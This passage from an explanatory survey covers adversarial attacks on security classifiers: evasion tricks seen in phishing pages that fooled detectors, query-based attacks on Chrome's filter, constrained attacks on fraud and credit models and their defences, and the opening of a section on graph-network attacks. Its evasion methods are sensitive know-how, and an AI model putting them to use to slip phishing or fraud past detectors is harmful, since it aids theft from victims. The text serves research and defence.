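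score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = w₁ + Σ wᵣ Π v_f

Here w₁ is a constant, wᵣ is the weight of rule r, and the product multiplies the values v_f of all the features in that rule. The filter flagged a page if the score was at least 0.5, which happens when x is zero or more.

Suppose w₁ is −1.0. One rule adds 1.5 to x if a page asks for a password and links mainly to another website. Another adds 0.8 if the page mentions a certain brand. A fake login page that meets both rules has x = 1.3 and a score of 0.79, so the filter flags it. If the page no longer links mainly to another website, one factor in the first rule's product is zero, so that rule adds nothing. Then x is −0.2, the score is 0.45, and the page passes.

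Academic detectors use similar clues in a page's code. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) analyses 22 such clues. One is the share of images and links that come from other domains. A share below 0.15 suggests a benign page, and one above 0.30 suggests phishing. Other clues include whether the title contains the site's domain name and whether the page hides some of its elements.

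Visual phishing detectors take a screenshot of a page, try to recognise the brand from its logo or layout, and check whether the page's address belongs to that brand. A page that looks like PayPal's but has a different address is suspicious. Phishers can't easily avoid this check, because their page must resemble the real one to deceive people. But the detector can't do the check if it fails to recognise the brand.

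### Pages that confused a commercial detector

The best-known field evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector, which used several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing pages and finding login forms.

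The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers concentrated on the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. The detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 screenshots to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The ones they discarded were just unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

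The table shows the methods they found in the 100 pages.

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. Many of the changes stop software from reading the text in an image, a technique phishers had used for decades. Making them takes an image editor and some guesswork, but no gradient calculations. If someone made these changes to mislead the detector, the pages are adversarial examples, even though the changes are crude.

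Nobody knows how many of the pages got past the whole detector. It gave uncertain results for the 9,174 pages, although a later paper calls them false negatives. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces a record of the case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to this record, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other components identified them as phishing. Only about 2% of the screenshots examined were possible adversarial examples.

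The sample favoured crude methods because the researchers examined only pages with an uncertain score. A well-optimised attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would look at it. Slight changes to pixels are also hard to notice in a screenshot. Because the detector used only images, the study cannot show how often phishers alter a page's code.

The security vendor Push Security reports that some phishing kits, which are ready-made software for building fake pages, automatically vary a page's code and randomise its title. The page looks nearly the same to every visitor, but its code no longer matches the known code that some detectors look for.

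*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) reports a much larger test of detectors that judge pages by appearance, using 451,000 real phishing sites. Some models that were highly accurate on curated collections did far worse on these sites. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found three main causes. Some pages attacked the detectors' processing steps directly, some imitated harmless logos, and others used simple tricks such as leaving the logo out. The direct attacks suggest that some phishers know how such detectors work, but they don't show that anyone used an optimisation program.

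### Laboratory attacks with feedback

In the laboratory, attackers do much better. Lei and colleagues took phishing pages that Google's filter had caught, then deleted and added elements until each page passed. They succeeded every time, whether the attacker knew the rules and their weights, only the rules, or only each page's score. An altered page took less than a second on average to produce and looked and worked like the original. They then tried altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security firm Bitdefender whose design was secret. Up to 81.25% of the pages passed, which is another case of transferability.

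*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) studied a weaker attacker, who makes low-effort changes without querying the detector. The most realistic changes reduced some detectors' performance by 3–10% and did not affect others. Montaruli and colleagues attacked the same detectors with a program that received a confidence score after each attempt. The program tried changes that preserve a page's appearance and function, and kept those that lowered the score. After 30 queries, it could evade the detectors completely. They also note that some of the low-effort changes, made without such feedback, had raised pages' scores.

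Google later added an image classifier to Chrome's detector, so a phishing page has to get past two models. Miao and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, bypassed the image classifier completely while preserving the look of the pages, and found that the earlier attack still worked on the other model. Chrome's detector was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, so it may still stop many ordinary phishing pages even though researchers can reliably defeat it.

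Lei and colleagues also proposed a defence, Pelican, which compares the structure of a new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test. But they had made those pages to fool Google's filter, not Pelican, so this was not an adaptive attack. The kits that Push Security describes, which substantially change the code of each copy, could be a harder test.

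How realistic these attacks are depends largely on where the detector runs. If it runs in the browser, phishers can test pages freely on their own copy, as malware authors can with antivirus software. The commercial detector in the field study gave almost no feedback. To learn whether it had flagged a phishing page, an attacker had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait for its address to appear on a blocklist. Thirty queries are very few when each returns a score at once, but they could be difficult to make if each one exposes a phishing page and takes hours or days.

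### Attackers in research papers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% covered only deep neural networks and 63% used images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five included an experiment on a real system. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time.

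In some papers, a white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model, and in others only the model. Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge of a single model, although a real attacker faces a whole system and may know one part of it well and the rest not at all.

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, which makes it hard to send many queries quickly. The second checks whether the user obtained the account legitimately, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. The last uses classifiers to examine the content of a post, which is the step that most research papers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The response may also vary, because the system can delete the post, ask the user to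 solve a puzzle, or wait.

Researchers often use the number of queries as a measure of an attack's cost. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure with records from a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
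|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not described |
| Third | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Automated, probably little human work |

The contest ranked teams by how few queries they used, so the winners waited to see how many the others needed and then worked carefully by hand. A criminal would probably have preferred the third or fourth team's method, unless the detector's owner blocked users who sent many queries.

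### What an evasion is worth

A phisher gains nothing from a page that passes the detector if visitors then recognise it as fake. The expected profit is roughly

N × p × q × v − c.

N is the number of people sent to the phishing page, p is the chance that the page gets past the detector, and q is the share of visitors it deceives. The average value of a stolen login is v, and c is the cost of making and distributing the page. Most laboratory studies measure only p.

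In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) measured q by showing 470 people in the United States screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand. All participants saw some legitimate pages. Half also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw altered ones, some from the 100 in the field study and some that the researchers had made to evade their own detector. The table shows how many phishing pages the participants recognised.

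| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by researchers: typing errors added | 85% |
| Altered by researchers: three other changes | 50–56% |
| Altered pages from the field study | 63% |

The three other changes were extra images at the bottom of the page, a new background and a password field that displays what the visitor types. None made a statistically significant difference. Even participants who recognised these pages as phishing rarely mentioned the alteration. Only 4% of the comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, while 74% of comments on pages with typing errors mentioned the errors.

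Evading a detector by adding typing errors therefore loses the phisher many victims. The errors reduce the share of visitors deceived from 49% to 15%, so a page with errors must get through more than three times as often to deceive as many people. Even if it always gets through, it deceives more people than an unaltered page only when the detector stops more than 69% of unaltered pages. Errors can still help against a strong detector, such as the one Yuan and colleagues built, which caught 98% of phishing pages. Of 1,000 people sent to unaltered pages, about 10 would be deceived, compared with 150 for pages with errors that always passed and more than 400 for pages with a new background that always passed. A phisher who can evade the detector by changing the background therefore has no reason to add errors. A suspicious visitor may also report the page, which shortens its life and reduces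 N.

These figures are rough. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so ordinary users would probably recognise fewer of the pages. The pages from the field are also hard to compare with the unaltered ones. Only 28 of the 100 matched the brands in the study, and they covered just eight brands. Different people had made them, and careless work unrelated to evading a detector may have made them easier to recognise.

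The cost c also includes more than computing. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not optimising an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get through. This is a good reason for a company with limited staff to deal with blurred logos first.

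### Does "not observed" mean "not a threat"?

The field evidence supports the conclusion that phishers often succeed with simple methods, but nobody has shown that they use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say of gradient use that "we cannot prove it yet". Unless investigators find the attacker's software or the attacker confesses, they can rarely tell whether an alteration to a page came from a lucky guess or a search. Even if they could always tell, finding no optimised page among 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3% among pages of that kind. The sample also excluded pages that the detector had confidently accepted.

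Later papers have treated the finding as stronger than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and because the features constrain each other. These reasons are sound, but the paper relies on an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it adds no new evidence from the field.

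Whether attackers use gradients is also too narrow a test of their sophistication. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best and repeat, much as a gradient attack does but with less guidance. Montaruli and colleagues' program also works without gradients. Criminals could therefore search systematically without computing gradients, and defeat detectors as thoroughly as laboratory attacks do.

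The argument from cost is strongest for the present. While a blurred logo works, a phisher has little reason to build anything better. But each improvement in detecting blurred logos lowers p for the simple method and makes the more elaborate one relatively more profitable. Searches are also taking less effort. Once somebody has written the search program, each further page takes seconds, and a kit can distribute the program to phishers who could not have written it. Some kits already automate part of the search by varying their own code. Language models may reduce the programming needed, as they did in attacks on some image defences. In those attacks, however, the models had the defences' code, and phishers usually lack a detector's code unless the detector runs on their own computers.

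There is little field evidence about attacks on phishing detectors built on large language models. Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *From ML to LLM*, extended laboratory tests to these detectors, but such tests cannot show what criminals will do once the detectors are widely used. Security companies could learn more by manually checking a random sample of the pages their detectors confidently accept. Any successful optimised attack would be among those pages, which the 2022 study did not examine.

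## Fraud and credit models: attacks that must produce valid records

Unlike a phisher, who can rewrite almost any part of a fake page, someone who applies for a loan or pays with a stolen card controls only some of the fields in the record, and those fields must be consistent with the others. These limits give fraud and credit models some protection. Experimental results differ on how much, largely because researchers have enforced the limits in different ways.

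### Records with rules

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular models, only five of them on finance. They describe three kinds of rule that a feasible example must follow:

- Mutability: the attacker cannot change some fields, such as a date of birth or a credit agency's records.
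- Structure: each field has a type and a range, so an age must be a whole number and a card must belong to a real network.
- Dependencies: some fields determine or limit others. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, for example.

Categories cause particular trouble for attacks designed for images. A model usually receives a category in one-hot encoding, which gives each option its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. If the columns are Visa and Mastercard, an image attack might change a Visa card from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any card. Pixels don't have this problem because every brightness between two valid values is also valid.

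A small change can also alter the facts. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", which affects only one field but gives a lender good reason to refuse the loan. Overstating income doesn't change an applicant's likelihood of default, so approving the loan is an error. But an applicant who asks for $9,500 instead of $10,000 will owe less, and the correct decision may change. Experiments on loan data generally keep the original label in both cases.

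### Decision trees and low thresholds

Many fraud models are boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is over $500, and the model adds up the results of many trees. Raising a payment from $450 to $460 may not change the score, while raising it from $500 to $501 changes it abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for an image defence that rounds pixel values.

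Attackers can get around this by using only the model's outputs. The boundary attack, for instance, starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it step by step towards the fraudulent one, as long as the model still accepts it. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted this and two similar attacks to fraud detection at Sony.

At first the attacks did poorly, because the standard attack software counted a record as passing once its fraud score fell below 0.5. Fraud is so rare that models give almost every record a low score, and operators set the threshold much lower. If the threshold is 0.1, the software might stop at a score of 0.4 and report success, although the operator would still block the payment. After Cartella and colleagues supplied the real threshold and made other adjustments, the attacks succeeded on every fraudulent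 record in their test.

The altered records succeeded 13.6% of the time against a production system. The attacker did not know the model but had the training data, and prepared the records on a surrogate model. Few real fraudsters would have that data. This success rate could still be profitable for an attacker with little to lose from failed attempts, but it is less attractive to a thief who may lose a stolen card each time an attempt fails.

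### Measuring performance when fraud is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model because fraud is rare. In one widely used set of card payments, 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that accepts every payment is 99.83% accurate but catches no fraud. Researchers therefore often report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of frauds that the model catches. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for raising an alarm falls.

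The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average of the precision at each fraud, going down the list from the highest score. Suppose a model ranks ten payments by risk, and the two frauds come first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75. If a thief alters the top-ranked fraud so that it drops to last place, the frauds come third and tenth, the precisions become 1/3 and 2/10, and the average falls to 0.27. A model that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate in both cases.

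A random ranking has a PR-AUC about equal to the share of frauds or defaults in the data. A PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore excellent if 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, but poor if 20% of borrowers default.

### One loan application, four tests

The monthly instalment on a loan follows from a formula:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

Here L is the amount, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. For $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. If the applicant lowers the amount to $9,500, the instalment must be $315.54. Any other figure makes the record invalid, so the lender's software can reject it before it reaches the model.

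*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods of handling such rules when testing a model. The table applies each method to a fictional applicant with two late payments on file at a credit agency.

| Test | Amount | Instalment | Late payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $10,000 | $332.14 | 2 | The model rejects it |
| Unconstrained attack | $9,500 | $325.00 | 1 | The model accepts it, but the instalment is wrong |
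| Filtering afterwards | – | – | – | The tester discards the altered record |
| Repair during the attack | $9,500 | $315.54 | 1 | Valid, but the applicant cannot edit the late payments |
| Repair with a mask | $9,500 | $315.54 | 2 | Valid and within the applicant's power |

Filtering removes the invalid records from the results of the unconstrained attack. Repair corrects the record after every step, so the attack can account for the correction when it chooses the next step. The mask is a list of zeros and ones that multiplies each proposed change, so fields marked 0 stay unchanged. The last two records may or may not fool the model, so they have to be tested.

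Repairing invalid records is more realistic than filtering them out, because lenders normally calculate the instalment themselves, so an applicant who asks for $9,500 doesn't need to know the formula.

### What FraudBench found

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. Lending Club contains loans from a US lender, and the model predicts which borrowers will default. IEEE-CIS contains online card payments, Sparkov contains simulated card payments, and CCFD contains card payments with anonymised fields. They took a tenth of each dataset, used a fifth of that sample for testing, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

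The main target was a small neural network. The attack, CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent for tabular data. It took ten steps and could change each numerical field by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The table's last three columns give the average number of altered records that both changed the model's prediction and satisfied the rules.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | Valid successes after filtering | With repair | With repair and mask |
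|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

On Lending Club, the unconstrained attack lowered the PR-AUC to 0.105. With 20% of borrowers defaulting, that is about as low as the measure can go, and it means the model ranked nearly all the defaulters as safer than nearly all the good borrowers. Yet hardly any of the altered records were valid, and filtering out the invalid ones brought the PR-AUC back to 0.306. With repair, the attack found thousands of valid records, so a lender that relied on filtering would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

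The mask raised the count further, even though it limits what the attacker can change, because more of the changed predictions came from valid records. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions in total both with repair alone and with the mask, but the share from valid records rose from 73% to 100%. The repair corrected only the instalment, while the attack also altered other fields in ways that broke other rules. The mask prevented this by freezing those fields.

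On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect. With repair alone, the attack changed roughly 200 predictions, about half of them with valid records. With the mask it changed only 4.3, and the PR-AUC was 0.412, close to its value without an attack. Zeng and colleagues explain that the result depends on how much the fields an attacker can edit overlap with those the model relies on. Borrowers state their own income, loan purpose and the amount they want, and these fields affect the Lending Club model's predictions. In the payment data, most of the useful information is in fields the payer cannot edit. A lender could therefore make its model harder to fool by giving more weight to facts it has checked itself, though it would lose whatever the applicant's own statements add.

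### What the counts leave out

These counts include any changed prediction and are not success rates. Some of the changes may be good loans that the attack turned into predicted defaults, which no applicant would want.

The budget also doesn't account for what each change costs the attacker in money. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, studied about 396,000 Lending Club loans, in which the standard deviation was roughly $61,600 for annual income and $8,360 for the loan amount. If the spread is similar in FraudBench, its attacker can overstate income by about $6,200 or ask for about $840 less. The budget treats these two changes as equal, although typing a higher income costs nothing unless the lender checks it, while borrowing $840 less defeats part of the purpose of applying.

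The same budget prevents the repaired attacks on payments from changing any category. A column can move only from 1 to 0.9 or from 0 to 0.1, and the repair then restores the category with the highest value, which is always the original one. A real thief can buy a different kind of product or use a different card, so the counts for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov may be too low.

The results come from only three seeds, which is few for such rare events. A CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds, and PR-AUC without an attack had a standard deviation of 0.189 across runs.

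The most realistic tests also leave out XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree model, because CAPGD needs gradients. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with a method that needs only the model's outputs, but without repair or a mask. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did better than XGBoost under the unconstrained attack (0.109 against 0.037) but worse after filtering (0.432 against 0.548), so a bank's choice between the two would depend on the test.

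### Defences, and a suspiciously good result

Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with two other defences. They used repair and a mask except on CCFD, where the anonymised fields have no known rules. One defence, clipping, replaced any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the nearest value inside that range. The other averaged the predictions of a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack.

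| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Clipping had little chance of working, because an attack that moves each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations creates almost no values extreme enough to clip. Clipping also changes extreme values in records that were not attacked. Unusually large payments can be a sign of fraud, so this may be why clipping made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Averaging three models helped only on CCFD, where the results are least certain.

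Adversarial training was the best defence on the three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the trained network did slightly better under attack (0.316) than the undefended network did without one (0.308). The training may have improved the network in general, or the network may have learned to recognise this particular attack, since Zeng and colleagues used the same attack for training and testing.

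Niewzwaag and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible. Their attacker could change only the applicant's income, debts, use of credit, loan purpose and postcode. They measured performance by ROC AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen default. The attack lowered a logistic regression's AUC only moderately, from 0.904 to 0.862. After adversarial training, a neural network scored between 0.952 and 0.959 on attacked records, while the same kind of network with ordinary training scored only 0.903 on unaltered records.

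A model should not classify altered applications more accurately than honest ones. The trained network probably did so because the attacks always pushed records towards the "fully paid" label, and it learned to spot the traces they left. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. Niewzwaag and colleagues also found that training against gradient attacks gave little protection against an attack that set random fields to extreme values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even results.

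### Searching for valid records

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested more than 200 neural networks on five datasets with a stronger attack. It first runs CAPGD, whose full version builds the rules into the search:

xₜ₊₁ = R(Π(xₜ + ηₜ sign(∇ₓ[L(θ, xₜ, y) − Σ penalty(xₜ, ωᵢ)])))

L is the model's loss, Π keeps the record within the budget, and R is the repair. The step size ηₜ shrinks when progress stalls. Each rule ωᵢ has a penalty that grows as the record gets further from obeying it. For the rule about accounts, the penalty could be the number of open accounts minus the total number, when that is positive. The gradient then points towards records that fool the model without breaking many rules.

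A slower search follows, using a genetic algorithm called MOEVA. It maintains a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and keeps the best for the next round. It evaluates each record by the model's score, the size of the change, and the number and severity of broken rules. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

Simonetto and colleagues did not let attacks on the Lending Club data change 19 fields that the lender controls. They counted an attack as a failure if it produced an invalid record. The table shows the percentage of defaulting loans that five kinds of network classified correctly.

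| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, all five networks did about equally well on unaltered loans, but four of them failed almost completely under attack. Adversarial training fixed this for TabTransformer and RLN, but it made STG and TabNet miss most or all defaults even on unaltered loans. Adding synthetic records to the training data often helped adversarial training, but no single way of generating them was best for every network and dataset.

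Counting invalid records as failed attacks is reasonable, since a lender would reject them. But a model's high accuracy may then show only that the attack was bad at producing valid records. In the same benchmark, networks that detect Windows malware were still 92% to 99% accurate under attack. Each program is described by 24,222 features, most of which appear in the validity rules, and Simonetto and colleagues call this dataset the hardest to attack. Other attacks, which add content directly to working programs, have evaded malware detectors far more often.

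### Models that learn from examples in the input

Tabular foundation models are a recent kind of neural network, already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, that a lender can use without training them on its own data. The lender gives the model several thousand past loans with known outcomes, called the context, and a new application, and the model predicts the new loan's outcome in one pass. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the combined attack from TabularBench.

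On the Lending Club dataset, TabPFNv2 caught 59.7% of defaults before the attack and 9.0% after it, while TabICL fell from 59.6% to 10.2%. Older tree models were also vulnerable. XGBoost fell from 67.9% to 10.3%, and a random forest, which combines many independently grown trees, fell from 64.6% to 27.5%. The newer models' broader training has not made them robust.

The attacker in this test knew the model and its context. When the context was a different sample of 10,000 loans from the same dataset, altered records still reduced TabPFNv2 to 32.6% on average. Records prepared using VIME, an ordinary network, reduced it to 9.9%, nearly as low as the direct attack. Foundation models can also serve as surrogates for attacking other models, so the attacker doesn't have to train one.

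Changing the context is a new way to defend such a model. Djilani and colleagues attacked some of the loans in the context, replaced them with the altered versions under the correct labels, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. The model's parameters stayed the same, but its examples now included disguised defaults. This raised TabPFNv2's detection rate under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% without hurting its performance on unaltered loans. Adjusting the parameters instead raised the detection rate only to 12.0%. An adversarially trained TabTransformer still did much better, at 69.9%.

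### How impossible records distort a score

Invalid records can make a model look less or more robust than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows both errors with AURORA, a tool that runs several attacks on a model and scores its robustness from 0 to 100. The paper's example is a tree model that detects network intrusions from four fields, two of them categorical.

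An unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it used category values as high as 247,739 where only 0 and 1 are valid. AURORA gives less weight to a changed prediction if the altered record is far from the original or breaks a rule, which reduced the figure to 0.12%. When the attack had to produce valid categories, it changed 42.9% of predictions. The 81.8% figure therefore overstates the danger, while 0.12% understates it, as filtering did on Lending Club.

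The model's final scores were accordingly lower against attacks that kept to valid values. It scored 65 on average and 13 against the most effective attack, compared with 83 and 73 for unconstrained attacks. The average of 65 is also misleading, because it includes an attack that never changed a prediction. The most effective valid attack changed 89.2% of predictions for 1,000 records in 0.17 seconds. Attackers can choose their method, so 13 is the more useful number for a defender. But it comes from a single model with very few fields and isn't evidence about fraud models in particular.

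### From one payment to many features

Benchmarks usually alter a model's inputs directly. At a payment company, many of those inputs summarise a card's history, which a thief can influence only by making payments. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, used real card data at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. They let the attacker change only the payment itself, then updated every input that depends on it. For example, if a card's payments over the past hour total $1,200, including the current payment of $100, cutting that payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150.

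Moving a payment to another time is harder to simulate because it changes which other payments count toward the hourly totals. Recalculating the totals exactly for every attempted change would have taken too long. Melo and colleagues instead trained a second model to estimate the new values for totals that cover few payments, such as those for a single card. They used the average for the new time for busy merchants, where one payment makes little difference.

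They also interviewed fraud experts about what each change costs a thief, and set the most expensive combination at 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Disguising the network connection | 3 |
| Disguising the location | 4 |
| Moving the payment by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Changing the amount | up to 26 |
| Using another card with the same characteristics | 33 |
| Using a completely different card | 49 |

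These costs reflect a thief's choices better than a limit of 0.1 standard deviations does, but they are not in dollars, and Melo and colleagues call them illustrative. One of their searches changed one field at a time, in random order, and kept each change that lowered the fraud score. This search works on boosted trees, which the company's model used.

Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% in performance under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, a model without this training did no better than guessing. The training lowered performance by 4% to 7% when nobody attacked. If gains and losses average out, it improves overall performance under moderate attacks once thieves disguise roughly one fraud in six.

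### Late labels and human review

To make that calculation, a company has to know how many frauds it is missing, and it finds out slowly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a working system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within the first day.

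Labels also arrive unevenly. Investigators have time to check only some alerts, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains, and the company learns about other frauds only if customers report them. A successful adversarial example raises no alert, so its label depends on a customer's report, which may come late or never because some customers rarely read their statements.

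Unreported fraud can make a model look better than it is. Suppose thieves make 100 fraudulent payments, the model flags 60 and investigators confirm them all. Customers have so far reported 10 of the 40 that passed. The company therefore knows of 70 frauds and calculates that its model caught 86% of them, but the true figure is 60%. If an attack gets 20 of the 60 flagged payments past the model, and customers again report a quarter of those that passed, the measured rate falls to 73% while the true rate falls to 40%.

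*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers to handle delayed labels. One learns from investigators' recent findings and the other from older, more complete labels, and a weight sets how much each contributes to the score. The first adapts quickly to new kinds of fraud, but only those the system already flags. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), fraudsters exploit the period before labels arrive by adapting their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones.

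When a lender rejects a loan application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so the label never arrives. The Lending Club data contain only approved loans, so tests on them cannot show how a model would perform on rejected applicants. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates this problem from delay. Late labels make the measured performance out of date but not biased, as long as the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions. The measurement becomes biased when those decisions determine which labels arrive. A company can reduce the bias by checking a random sample of cases, including payments that raised no alert.

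Human investigators may catch an altered payment by noticing a combination of details that the model accepted, but they mostly see the payments that the model flags. *FAA Framework* (2025) adds that they are fatigued by the number of alerts and must document the evidence for every decision. An attacker can also avoid changes that investigators are likely to notice. Cartella and colleagues put a larger penalty on changes to the fields that investigators check most often, and their attack then altered up to 64% fewer of these fields.

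Thieves face uncertainty too. Investigators may block a card after a payment has gone through. Lunghi and colleagues point out that each card has its own history, so a payment that passes on one card may fail on another, and that the model may change before the thief has learned enough about it. A thief with unlimited cards could overcome these problems by using each card once and working quickly, but nobody has established how many cards a realistic attack would take. Until someone does, a bank may put too little emphasis on robustness and risk a sudden wave of undetected fraud, or put too much on it and block more honest customers or miss more ordinary fraud every day.

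## Graph classifiers: changing a node's connections

The fraud models described so far judge each payment or application by its own record. Other systems also use connections, treating accounts, papers or reviewers as nodes in a graph and drawing an edge between two nodes linked by, for example, a friendship, a citation or a product that both people reviewed. In node classification, the operator knows some nodes' labels, and a model predicts the rest from the nodes' features and edges. The edges help because linked nodes often share a label, a tendency known as homophily. They also let an attacker change a node's predicted label without changing its features.

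### Averaging over neighbours

The usual model is a graph neural network (GNN). Each layer combines every node's numbers with those of its neighbours, then applies learned weights to produce the input for the next layer. The simplest version averages each node's numbers with its neighbours' numbers.

Suppose +1 stands for honest and −1 for fraudulent. An account and its three neighbours all have the value +1, so the average is 1. An attacker then links the account to five others with the value −1:

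(4 × 1 + 5 × (−1)) / 9 = −0.11

The average is now negative, and the model labels the account fraudulent. Changing the label is much harder for an account with thirty honest neighbours. It starts with 31 values of +1, so five new links only lower the average to 0.72, and the attacker needs 32 to make it negative.

If the model has a second layer and so averages twice, an attacker can change the target's classification without adding links to it. Suppose the target's three neighbours have no other links. The attacker hijacks all three and links each to five accounts with the value −1. Each neighbour's first average falls to (2 − 5)/7 = −0.43, while the target's stays at 1. The target's second average is then (1 − 3 × 0.43)/4 = −0.07. This takes 15 new links instead of five. An attacker who controls only two of the neighbours cannot succeed with any number of links, because the target and the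 third neighbour always outweigh them.

Most attacks aim at the graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses a weighted version of this average:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾), where Âᵤᵥ = 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) if u and v are linked, and 0 otherwise.

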